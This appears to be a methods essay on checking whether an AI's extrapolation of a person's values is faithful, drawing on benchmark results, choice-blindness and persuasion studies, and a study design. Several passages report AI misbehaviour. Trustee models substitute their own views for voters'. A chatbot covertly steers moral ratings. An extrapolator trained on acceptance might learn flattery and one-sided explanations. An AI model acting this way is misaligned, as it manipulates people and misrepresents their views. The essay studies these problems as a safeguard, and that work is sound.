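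*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models make this kind of mistake. In its hypothetical example, an assistant sees someone choose doctors who take time to explain treatments. These all happen to be family doctors, and the assistant starts recommending family doctors whether or not they explain anything.

Their test gives a model a series of choices that a user made between two AI agents. The agent the user prefers always pairs the same value with the same surface feature, such as avoiding harm with giving frequent updates. The other agent always has a rival value and the opposite feature, such as correcting past errors and giving few updates. The test question swaps the features, so one agent avoids harm but gives few updates, while the other corrects past errors and gives frequent updates. The model has to predict which agent the user would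 choose.

The researchers used 11 values and 20 pairs of surface features, including formal and informal language, in eight settings such as healthcare and law. They asked each of nine models 12,000 questions. The table shows how often each model followed the value. Choosing at random would match the value 50% of the time.

| Model | Standard question | Reasoning first | Told to follow the value |
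|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |

The average was 30%, so the models followed the surface feature about 70% of the time. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. Asking the models to reason first lowered the average to 25%, apparently because they often focused on the surface features in their reasoning. Showing them 40 examples instead of a handful made almost no difference, as we should expect when every example fits both explanations.

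For the same reason, following the surface feature isn't strictly an error. Some people care more about frequent updates than about what an agent puts first, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the reasonable prediction doesn't always follow the value. The result shows which explanation a model follows when the evidence supports both equally. When models were told to follow the value, which removes that ambiguity, every model still scored below 50%.

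The test may also make the surface features easier to notice. The researchers told the language model that wrote the choices never to name the values, but they didn't forbid it to name the features. In a check that the choices expressed the intended values, participants who knew which value a user preferred predicted the matching option 91% of the time. But they didn't have to work out the value from examples, so we don't know how well humans would do on the test itself. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

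The investigator can easily adapt the design for Mara by adding pairs in which an employed offender competes with an unemployed patient who has a clean record. An extrapolator that has learned the wrong feature will then predict that Mara chooses the offender.

### The same judgments by another route

The psychologist Paul Hoffman raised a related problem in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). Researchers can often predict a clinician's judgments with a formula that weights each piece of information about a patient and adds up the results. Hoffman warned that the clinician may reach those judgments in an entirely different way. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures.

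A formula for predicting Mara's choices might subtract 3 points per violent conviction from a patient's need and choose the patient with more points left. Mara might instead choose the sicker patient unless only that patient has a violent conviction and the gap in need is under 3 points. Apart from exact ties, the formula and Mara's rule agree on every pair in which neither patient has more than one conviction. But suppose one patient has a need of 9 and two convictions, and the other has a need of 5 and none. The formula chooses the second patient, because the first is left with 3 points. Mara's rule chooses the first, because the gap in need is 4 points.

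An extrapolation can be faithful even if it uses a different method from the person's own. If it claims only that Mara would choose a certain patient, it doesn't matter that the extrapolator used arithmetic where she used a rule. But if it claims that she thinks every further crime should count against a patient, it is unfaithful, because that view comes from the formula and not from her.

People can even make the same choice for opposite reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to stay in. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think his confidence means he has the better hand. We could find out which by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

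### When a faithful extrapolation predicts badly

An extrapolation can also be faithful and predict badly. If the smoker really wants to quit, an extrapolator that identifies this wish and predicts they will act on it will be wrong every day until they succeed. Someone who correctly extrapolates the view Mara would reach after a week's thought may fail to predict what she says this afternoon.

That makes low accuracy ambiguous, and the same reasoning could be used to excuse a bad extrapolator. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) provides some evidence of how this can go wrong. It uses political theory's distinction between a delegate, who votes as the people they represent would vote, and a trustee, who uses their own judgment about what is best. Fulay and colleagues had a language model invent 100 American voters, then had four models vote on their behalf in both roles.

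As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a "yes" and a "no" would serve the voter over time, and voted for the option with the higher total. In one version, it scored each option from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods and gave later periods less weight. Suppose "yes" scores 30 in the first period and 60 in the other five, while "no" scores 50 throughout. If all periods count equally, "yes" wins by 330 to 300. If each period counts 30% as much as the one before, "no" wins by about 71 to 56.

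On issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change, trustees that emphasised the long term generally voted more in line with the experts than delegates did. On contested issues, their votes moved towards the answer the model gave when it was not given a voter to represent. The table shows the percentage of voters for whom each model voted "yes", first as a delegate and then as a trustee.

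| Policy | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More immigration | 59 → 77 | 46 → 92 | 66 → 98 | 64 → 100 |
| Longer prison terms for violent crimes | 60 → 79 | 45 → 54 | 59 → 54 | 41 → 91 |
| Race and gender as factors in hiring and admissions | 70 → 60 | 57 → 26 | 63 → 89 | 56 → 95 |
| Higher tariffs on most imports | 63 → 99 | 57 → 91 | 60 → 56 | 64 → 3 |

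The trustees might have been right about the voters' interests where the delegates only reproduced their opinions. But on race and gender in hiring, Claude Haiku as trustee voted "yes" for 26% of the voters and GPT-4o mini for 95%, so they cast opposite votes for at least 69% of them. They can't both be faithful to those people, and because both models voted for the same people, the disagreement must come from the models.

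The movement towards expert opinion is also hard to interpret. On those issues the models' default views matched the experts', so a trustee that voted for its own default would have looked well informed. On tariffs, both Claude models instead moved further from the economists' consensus, which favours free trade. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could ask them what they would think after learning more.

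### Simulated people who are too rational

Peng et al. and Park et al. both found that their simulated people were more rational than the real ones. This makes the simulations less accurate wherever real people make systematic errors. It may not make them less faithful, because an extrapolator is supposed to leave out some errors, such as Fred's mistake about the box.

But a language model may also default to the same rational-sounding answers for everyone. Suppose Mara passes over violent offenders in six of eight pairs, but her digital twin does so in only two. The twin may have corrected her choices in light of her statement. To check, the investigator can build another twin from the data of a colleague who has written that offenders should wait longer. If that twin also passes over offenders in two pairs, and so does the model with no personal data, the leniency comes from the model.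 If the colleague's twin passes over them in seven, the model is at least responding to what people wrote.

The investigator can also check whether the twin disagrees with Mara on the answers she would change. Suppose she answers 100 questions quickly and the twin disagrees with 20 of her answers. She then reconsiders all 100 without seeing the twin's answers, and changes 15. If the twin's disagreements were unrelated to her changes, about 3 of the 15 changes (20%) would fall among those 20 answers by chance. If 12 do, and each of those 12 new answers matches the twin's, the twin has probably anticipated her corrections.

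Cases where someone departs from a textbook standard on purpose are also useful tests. A person who has heard Savage's argument and still agrees with Allais isn't making a mistake by their own standards. If their twin follows the sure-thing principle anyway, it has replaced their view with Savage's.

### Cases that separate the explanations

Changes like these to the cases could help to show whether Mara's treatment of offenders reflects a belief about desert or a prejudice.

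| Change to the case | If offenders deserve less | If she is prejudiced |
|---|---|---|
| A court has overturned the conviction | It should stop counting | It may still count |
| The crime was much more serious | It should count more | It may count about the same |
| The patient admits an assault but has no conviction | It should still count | It may count less |
| Mara has to decide quickly | It should count about the same | It may count more |

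Suppose the investigator shows her 60 close pairs of patients. In 20 of them, the sicker patient has no record, and she passes over that patient 5 times. In another 20, the sicker patient has a violent conviction, and she passes over that patient 15 times. In the last 20, a court has cleared the sicker patient of a violent crime. If she passes over 6 of these patients, she is treating them much like patients with no record, which fits a belief about what people deserve. If she passes over 13, the accusation itself seems to affect her, and few people would defend that as a principle.

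Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because someone could claim that Mara values avoiding anyone a court has ever accused. No set of cases can rule out every such explanation. The investigator has to assume that a belief about what people deserve responds to guilt and that a prejudice doesn't have to, and should state this assumption before collecting the answers. It is easier to accept than the assumption that her choices reflect her values, because it doesn't favour A or B in advance.

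### Considered judgments as the target

Scoring extrapolations against considered judgments avoids penalising them for leaving out errors that Mara would disown. The smoker's considered view is that they should quit, so an extrapolator that says so is scored as correct. Suppose extrapolation A matches 12 of Mara's 20 quick judgments and 17 of the 20 she makes with time and full information, while B matches 16 of the quick judgments and 11 of the considered ones. Then A's lower score on the quick judgments was probably due to Mara's lapses, not a fault in the extrapolation.

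Preferring slow judgments is a normative assumption, since no observation shows that an answer is closer to Mara's values because it took longer. Slow judgments can also contain the same errors as quick ones. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told philosophers to reflect, but the order of the cases still affected their judgments, though they reflected only briefly. So the investigator should include the patients with overturned convictions among the slow cases. If Mara still passes over 13 of those 20 patients after a week's thought, time hasn't removed the prejudice, and an extrapolation that matches her considered judgments may contain it too.

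## Whether a person can accept an extrapolation that is not theirs

If Mara's choices can't show whether she is prejudiced, an investigator could describe both explanations to her and ask which one she accepts. Her answer is useful only if she would reject an account that wasn't hers. In several experiments, people readily accepted accounts that weren't theirs, and some even defended them.

### One description for everybody

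Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, describes a trick he played on his introductory psychology class. The 39 students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were otherwise identical, and most of the 13 statements came from an astrology book. Asked to rate from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality, 34 of the 39 students gave it a 4 or 5.

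The students may have been right about the individual statements. For example, 38 of them marked "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" as true, and it probably was. Their mistake was to think that the questionnaire had uncovered it. Even the most critical student, who accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that overall verdicts mislead more than verdicts on single statements, and that a proper test needs varied predictions that differ from person to person.

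A similar extrapolation for Mara might be that she puts medical need first but thinks fairness sometimes requires looking at the whole person. Almost anyone on a hospital committee would accept this as a description of themselves, and it is compatible with both A and B.

Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, review the experiments that followed Forer's. In one, by Harris and Greene, people rated generic feedback as more accurate than feedback from their own personality test, but also as less individual. In other experiments, people thought a generic description fitted them better than it fitted people in general. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people can tell accuracy from uniqueness when asked about each directly. So the investigator should ask Mara whether an extrapolation is right about her, and whether it would be just as right about her colleagues.

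### Defending the opposite answer

Forer's students accepted statements that were mostly true of them, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, got people to accept moral positions that contradicted what they had just written. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

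The survey was on a clipboard. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss three of their answers, a slip of paper with some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the board, exposing different statements underneath. Two of the three statements now meant the opposite. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that they should be allowed to do so. The experimenter also put the new position into words ("so you do agree that…") to avoid misunderstandings.

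Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues. Even these figures include reversals they didn't mention until the experimenter explained the trick, when they claimed to have noticed them. In all, 69% accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged transcripts of the discussions and agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

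People with extreme views were more likely to notice that their answers had been reversed, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else. Participants noticed even fewer changes in a political version during a Swedish general election, detecting no more than 22% of the altered answers (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*).

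Some participants may have trusted the form more than their memory, because people can usually assume that the answers on their own form are theirs. But an extrapolator that tells Mara "your values imply A" gets the same kind of trust, and she may look for reasons why A is her view before asking herself whether it is.

### How long a reversal lasts

Hall and his colleagues explained the trick straight away, so they couldn't see whether the new opinions would last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They had 140 people rate 12 political proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected 48% of these changes. Half of the participants only had to confirm the answers on the screen, while the others also had to explain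 them. Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows how often their new rating was on the opposite side of the scale from their original one.

| Original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted the change | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Left alone | 11% | 12% |

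The 41% is probably too high an estimate of the trick's effect. People tended to accept changes to answers they had been less confident about, and they might have changed some of those anyway. Because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter, comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer. On a 100-point scale, the altered answers had moved about 13 points further than the unaltered ones after a few minutes, and about 5 points further after a week.

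Among people who accepted a change, those who had to explain the answer shifted about 10 points further at first than those who only confirmed it. Strandberg and colleagues report the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. This is a problem for the endorsement test because Mara may persuade herself of A while putting the argument for it in her own words. That is another reason to have her explain the argument for B too.

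Other experiments found weaker effects. Strandberg and colleagues cite one in which a shift in preferences between faces had disappeared after a week. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no change in voting intentions among people in Argentina. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. So if Mara accepts an extrapolation with less confidence than usual, that may be a sign that it doesn't fit her.

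### Five minutes with a chatbot

A short conversation with a chatbot can also change people's moral judgments without misleading them about what they said before. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people considered eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again.

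In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot tried to change the person's rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for either at random if it was 5. In the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. These neutral conversations were the study's only control. After 14 to 16 days, 47 people rated the acts again.

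| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Pushed towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those just after the conversation. The chatbot also nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way by themselves, so it is hard to say how much of the lasting shift the chatbot caused. To check for this drift, the researchers looked at acts that people had rated on the same side of the scale but hadn't discussed. The ratings of these acts didn't change in the first five minutes, so the conversations probably caused the immediate shift. Over the next two weeks, however,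 undiscussed acts with high ratings drifted down, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them narrowed.

No participant discussed the acts with a neutral chatbot, so perhaps any conversation about an act would have moderated people's views. A better design would take people with the same initial rating and steer half of them toward a higher rating and half toward a lower one.

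### Better than professional persuaders

AI models can also be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. Three of the experiments were about UK government policy. Compared with a neutral chat, elite debaters, including four world champions, raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points out of 100. AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

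In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7p compared with a neutral chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

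The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their messages averaged 294 words, and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. The quality of the information seems to have mattered less. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). People also barely noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

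Mara knows her own values better than most people know government policy, so she may be harder to persuade about her values. But the people in the park were also discussing their own moral views, and they missed about half of the reversals.

### When the extrapolator writes the explanation

In an endorsement test, the extrapolator often writes both the extrapolation and the reasons for it. If the extrapolator is a language model, it can probably argue as well for a wrong extrapolation as for a right one. Whether Mara accepts A then depends partly on whether A is faithful to her and partly on how well the extrapolator argues for it.

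She might accept A after reading this:

*You wrote that nobody should lose a place because of how they have lived, and you made no exception for crime.*

She might equally accept B after reading this:

*In six pairs out of eight, you gave the kidney to the patient who had never attacked anyone.*

Both explanations are accurate, but each leaves out the half of the record that counts against it. Mara may not remember enough of her choices to notice. An explanation could even misreport her choices, and the clipboard experiment suggests she might accept the false record and give her own reasons for it.

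This problem becomes more serious if a developer uses people's acceptance to train the extrapolator. Training would then reward anything that makes acceptance more likely, including flattery, generic claims and long explanations, so the acceptance rate could rise without the extrapolations becoming more faithful.

### Rejecting a faithful extrapolation

People can also reject a faithful extrapolation, for example because it is unwelcome. Most of the experiments that Dickson and Kelly review found that people accept flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones. Vanity may not fully explain this, because changing a description from flattering to unflattering can also change how many people it is true of. Among Forer's 13 statements, students were least likely to accept that some of their aspirations were unrealistic (12 of 39) and that their sexual adjustment had presented problems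 (18 of 39). These statements might have been less true than the others, or just less pleasant to admit.

Mara may also reject B because of its wording. "You punish patients for their past" and "you don't think a victim should wait behind an attacker" could describe the same six choices, but she might reject the first and accept the second. To find out whether she objects to the claim or the wording, the investigator can show her an unflattering and a sympathetic version of both A and B.

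Admitting to B could also embarrass Mara. If her colleagues have praised her statement, accepting B means telling them that she hasn't been following it. Embarrassment may also affect what people remember. Three weeks after Forer revealed his trick, he asked the students to recall their ratings. Of the 16 present who had given the sketch a 5, eight remembered a lower rating. Letting Mara answer in private and assuring her that nobody at the hospital will see her answers should help. The investigator should also have kept her original answers rather than rely on her memory of them.

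### How much an acceptance is worth

An acceptance is evidence only if Mara accepts faithful extrapolations more often than unfaithful ones. The investigator can estimate how often she accepts unfaithful ones by mixing in decoys, as in the test with independent readers. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that an extrapolation she accepts is faithful:

odds after = odds before × (share of faithful extrapolations accepted / share of decoys accepted)

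Suppose an extrapolation has a 50% chance of being faithful before Mara sees it. If she accepts 90% of faithful extrapolations and 60% of decoys, her acceptance raises the odds from 1 to 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. If she accepts only 20% of decoys, the odds rise to 4.5, or about 82%. The table also gives the results for a rejection.

| Faithful accepted | Decoys accepted | Probability faithful if she accepts | Probability faithful if she rejects |
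|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% | 71% | 38% |

When Mara accepts most of what she reads, as in the first row, a rejection is more informative than an acceptance. The third row could apply to unwelcome extrapolations such as B. She might reject these half the time even when they are faithful, so a rejection is fairly weak evidence that one is unfaithful. The investigator should therefore estimate separate rates for welcome and unwelcome extrapolations.

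If Mara accepts four of 20 decoys, her true acceptance rate for decoys could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. If she also accepts 90% of faithful extrapolations, her acceptance would raise the probability that an extrapolation is faithful from 50% to between 67% and 94%. To estimate her acceptance rate for faithful extrapolations, the investigator needs some that are already known to be faithful. The investigator could use considered judgments that Mara made earlier and the extrapolator never saw, rewritten in the same style as the other extrapolations.

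### Making acceptance harder to get

Decoys should match the real extrapolations in length, tone and how flattering they are, or Mara could tell them apart without thinking about her values. Some should come from people who disagree with her about kidneys, and a few should be as generic as Forer's sketch. The investigator can tell her beforehand that some of the extrapolations come from other people's statements. Dickson and Kelly report several experiments in which people rated a description as more accurate when told it was written specifically for them, so the warning should prevent some undeserved acceptances.

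A second control is to argue for the opposite answer. This matters because, in the gambling experiments Herweg and colleagues describe, people on both sides often switched after reading the case against their own choice. Mara can hear the arguments about criminal records for the first time only once, but the investigator can spread the test over many questions. Suppose the extrapolator answers 40 questions about her values. For a random half, she reads a case for its answer, and for the other half, an equally strong case for the opposite answer.

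If she accepts the extrapolator's answer on 18 of the first 20 questions and the opposite answer on 14 of the other 20, the rates are 90% and 70%. They add up to 160%, so on at least 60% of the questions she would apparently have accepted whichever answer she read a case for. If she accepts only 3 of the 20 opposite answers, that minimum falls to 5%, and her acceptances depend much more on the answers themselves. These percentages are rough, because each half has only 20 questions. They also don't show whether the question about criminal records is one where she would accept either answer. To find out, the investigator could give some people whose statements and choices resemble Mara's a case for A and others a case for B.

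Someone other than the extrapolator should write the explanations, so that the extrapolator can't make up for a weak claim with a strong explanation. The extrapolator gives the writer only a claim and the passages or choices it relies on. The writer, who doesn't know which claims are decoys, then writes a case of the same length for each claim. If the writer is another AI model, it may still be persuasive enough to get decoys accepted. The investigator should therefore limit each explanation to about 50 words, near the length at which the AI models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lost their advantage over the coached debaters. Someone should also check every statement about Mara's record, because readers are poor at spotting false claims.

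Finally, the investigator can ask Mara again later, without the explanations. If a well-written case swayed her for an afternoon, its effect should fade, whereas a view she already held should remain. A week is probably too short, because people still partly held their altered political answers after that long. Several months would be better, but in that time Mara may change her mind for other reasons or forget a good argument along with the bad ones. Asking her about questions she never discussed would show how much her views drift anyway, and a short, neutral reminder of the reasons on both sides would help her remember the arguments.

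### Reasons and pressure

These controls may seem to treat persuasion as contamination, even though reflection consists of being persuaded by good reasons. Rawls's reflective equilibrium depends on such persuasion, and Savage changed his mind this way. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to raise considerations that a thoughtful person might well have missed, such as whether the harm was irreversible or what pressure the wrongdoer was under. Hall and colleagues suggest that their participants' readiness to argue for the other side may show an openness suited to complicated questions. If Mara accepts A because someone pointed out a good reason for it, her acceptance could be a considered judgment of the best kind.

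This reply is right that a change of mind doesn't count against the result, but Mara may have been responding to pressure rather than reasons. If she was responding to reasons, worse reasons should have been less likely to persuade her. The investigator can test this by giving her sound explanations for some extrapolations and equally fluent but flawed ones for others, such as explanations whose conclusions don't follow from the passages they cite. If she accepts 17 of 20 extrapolations with sound explanations and 6 of 20 with flawed ones, the quality of the reasons matters to her. If she accepts 17 and 16, something else is persuading her, perhaps the confident tone. The investigator should show her the flaws afterwards, so that she doesn't leave with views based on them.

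A reason should also affect her other judgments. If Mara accepts A because she now thinks that hospitals should not punish people, she should object when a ward gives a convicted patient worse food. Pressure may change only the answer it was aimed at. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot led some people to judge an act less harshly, but they did not significantly lower the punishment they wanted for it. That might be a sign of pressure, but they could also have believed that the act deserved the same punishment even if it was less wrong.

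The investigator can also tell Mara how the explanation came about, including who wrote it, what it left out, and that other people read the opposite case. If she still accepts A, she isn't relying on a one-sided account. The people in the chatbot experiment gave their ratings without this chance, because nobody had told them the chatbot was steering them.

Sometimes a sound case for A would persuade a person, and so would a sound case for B. Either way she would be responding to reasons, but her values may have left the question open until she read one of the cases. Accepting A can make it her view from then on, but it doesn't show that A followed from the values she already had, which would take evidence from before the conversation.

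## How to combine the tests in one study

If a conversation can give Mara a new view as easily as reveal one she already holds, the investigator should collect all the other evidence before the conversation starts. One study could do this for Mara and 200 other people. The other participants make the averages more precise, their extrapolations serve as decoys for hers, and their answers show how well an extrapolator could do without knowing anything about her.

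### The order of the tests

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Week 0 | Everyone writes a short statement and judges 60 pairs of patients, which together form the source |
| Week 1 | The extrapolator writes its extrapolations, and the investigator locks them |
| Weeks 2–4 | Everyone judges 32 new pairs and 8 repeated pairs in each of three sessions |
| Weeks 2–5 | Blinded readers compare the extrapolations with the statements |
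| Week 5 | Everyone judges 20 new pairs slowly, with the relevant facts and a chance to revise |
| Week 6 | Everyone reads extrapolations with reasons and accepts or rejects them |
| Month 6 | Everyone judges 20 more pairs and says again what they accept |

A coin toss decides whether each person writes the statement before or after judging the first pairs, since either could influence the other. The investigator locks the extrapolations by depositing them with an outside archive that records the date. Each extrapolation includes positions on the same 12 considerations, such as age, smoking and violent crime, and a probability for every choice its subject is about to make. The deposit also includes the baselines, the decoys and the plan for analysing the results, so nobody can adjust them once the answers come in.

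The readers can work at any time after week 1, because nothing they do reaches Mara. The endorsement test has to come last, because explaining the reasons for an extrapolation can change the judgments that the other tests measure. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from fixed moral rules or from overall consequences. Afterwards, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in how far they followed rules and 1.0 in how far they followed consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.5 and 0.7. People judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have been remembering their earlier answers, but that would spoil a prediction test just as much as a real change in their views.

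Talking to a chatbot can briefly change the values people report, even if the chatbot takes no side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to write advice about three dilemmas and fill in a values questionnaire after each. Before writing about the second dilemma, most of them discussed it with a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything, while a control group read a fixed text written by AI. Compared with the control group, the chatbot group gave more weight to personal goals and less to other people, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the questionnaire's scale. The difference had almost vanished by the third dilemma. The investigator should therefore collect the statements on a plain form, not through a chatbot interview just before the first pairs.

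No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run all four tests on the same people, though we could easily have missed a small one. The closest may be *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), in which 20 people chatted with an AI companion for about a month. A model then used the chats to predict their answers to a 57-question survey of values. Its predictions were exactly right 30% of the time and within one point on a six-point scale 64% of the time. Participants also rated four unlabelled answers to personal questions, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Answers based on their own chats averaged 4.8, those based on randomly chosen values averaged 3.7, and those designed to be their opposite averaged 2.3.

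Finally, participants read the model's reasons for its survey answers. One participant had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading the explanation, he said that the model was right and that he just didn't think about it. Yun and colleagues treat this as a case of deferring to a fluent explanation. If he had filled in the survey after reading it, the model's mistake might have counted as a correct prediction. The procedure didn't include a second round of the survey or outside readers, and the ratings didn't separate an answer's content from its style.

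### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

An extrapolator that predicts badly can always claim to have been aiming at Mara's reflective judgments, and one that Mara rejects can claim to have followed her text. So the locked file should say which target each extrapolation aims at, and what result would show that it missed. Reasonable criteria for the extrapolator might be these:

- **Prediction:** it fails if its average accuracy is less than 5 points above always choosing the commonest answer, or if each extrapolation predicts another participant as well as its own subject.
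- **Stability:** it fails if putting the source material in a different order changes more than one claim in ten.
- **Readers:** it fails if they accept its claims less than 20 points more often than claims that belong to somebody else.
- **Endorsement:** it fails if people accept their own extrapolations less than 20 points more often than other people's.

The exact thresholds are a judgment call, but it matters more that the investigator can't change them later. The second half of the prediction criterion guards against a weakness that Wang and colleagues found when they reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with digital twins. The twins could reproduce average results while giving little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and more information about each person didn't reliably fix this.

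A test is inconclusive, and should not count against the extrapolator, if its participants repeat their own choices less than 70% of the time, if kappa between its readers is below 0.4, or if its participants accept more than half of the decoys.

The study can also measure the extrapolator's average accuracy much more precisely than its accuracy for Mara. Each person judges 96 new pairs quickly. If the extrapolator gets about 75% of Mara's right, its true accuracy for her could be about 9 points higher or lower. Its average across all 201 people would have a margin of error of only about 1.5 points, if accuracy varies between people by around 10 points. An extrapolator could therefore pass easily overall while its result for Mara remained in doubt.

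### Comparing people and tests

Before using several tests to judge an extrapolation, the investigator needs to know whether they measure anything about the person. Campbell and Fiske (1959) addressed this problem for psychological tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. In one of their examples, a 1934 study, children's classmates rated their courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test, so the ratings probably reflected a general impression of each child.

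Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method. Campbell and Fiske found that psychological tests often failed to meet this standard.

The same logic works for Mara with people in place of traits. Each test can give her a score on each of the 12 considerations, showing how much that consideration counts for her. Her choices yield one set of scores, her statement yields another through the readers, and the claims she accepts yield a third. The investigator then correlates the sets across the 12 considerations, for every person and every pair of people. The averages might look like this:

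| | Same test | Different tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 0.80 (asked again) | 0.55 |
| Different people | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Scores from different people on different tests still agree at 0.30, because nearly everyone puts medical need first. Using the same test adds 0.15, and measuring the same person adds 0.25. Different tests of one person therefore agree more (0.55) than the same test does for different people (0.45), as they should. If those two figures were 0.40 and 0.65, Mara's choices would match a stranger's choices better than they matched her own statement. The form of the question would then affect the scores more than the person answering it, and agreement between an extrapolation and a single test would be little evidence that the extrapolation is faithful.

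The comparison also shows whether Mara's statement and choices conflict only about violent crime or about everything. If they agree about the other 11 considerations, the tests are probably working and the disagreement about crime needs explaining.

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with no sharp line between them. Asking Mara to judge the same pair again is close to a test of reliability, while comparing her choices with what strangers find in her statement is closer to a test of validity. But if one language model both writes the extrapolations and replaces the human readers, agreement between its extrapolations and its readings is closer to reliability, because both depend on the same model's assumptions.

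Some of the necessary measurements already exist. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) measured the same people's values with a standard questionnaire and a series of everyday scenarios, and repeated five of the scenarios with the options in a different order. People were consistent on the repeated scenarios 69.4% of the time. The study did not extrapolate anyone's values, but it shows that one group of people can complete several methods and a set of repeats.

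### When the tests disagree

The tests will sometimes point in different directions, and each combination suggests what to do next.

| Result | Likeliest explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts well, but readers don't find it in the text | The person acts on a value or a bias that the statement leaves out | Vary the cases, for example by adding overturned convictions |
| Readers find it in the text, but it predicts badly | The person holds the principle without applying it, or worded it too broadly | Compare it with the slow judgments, then ask what the wording covers |
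| Predicts well and readers find it, but the person rejects it | It is unwelcome, badly worded or out of date | Offer a sympathetic version in private, and repeat some choices |
| The person accepts it, but it predicts badly and readers don't find it | The explanation persuaded them, or they have changed their mind | Argue for the opposite claim to similar people, and ask again in six months |
| Passes every test, but so do other people's extrapolations | It is generic | Use cases on which this person differs from most others |
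| The person's answers are steady, but the extrapolation changes with the order of the source | The extrapolator is unstable | Vary the order and model, and report the claims that change as unsettled |
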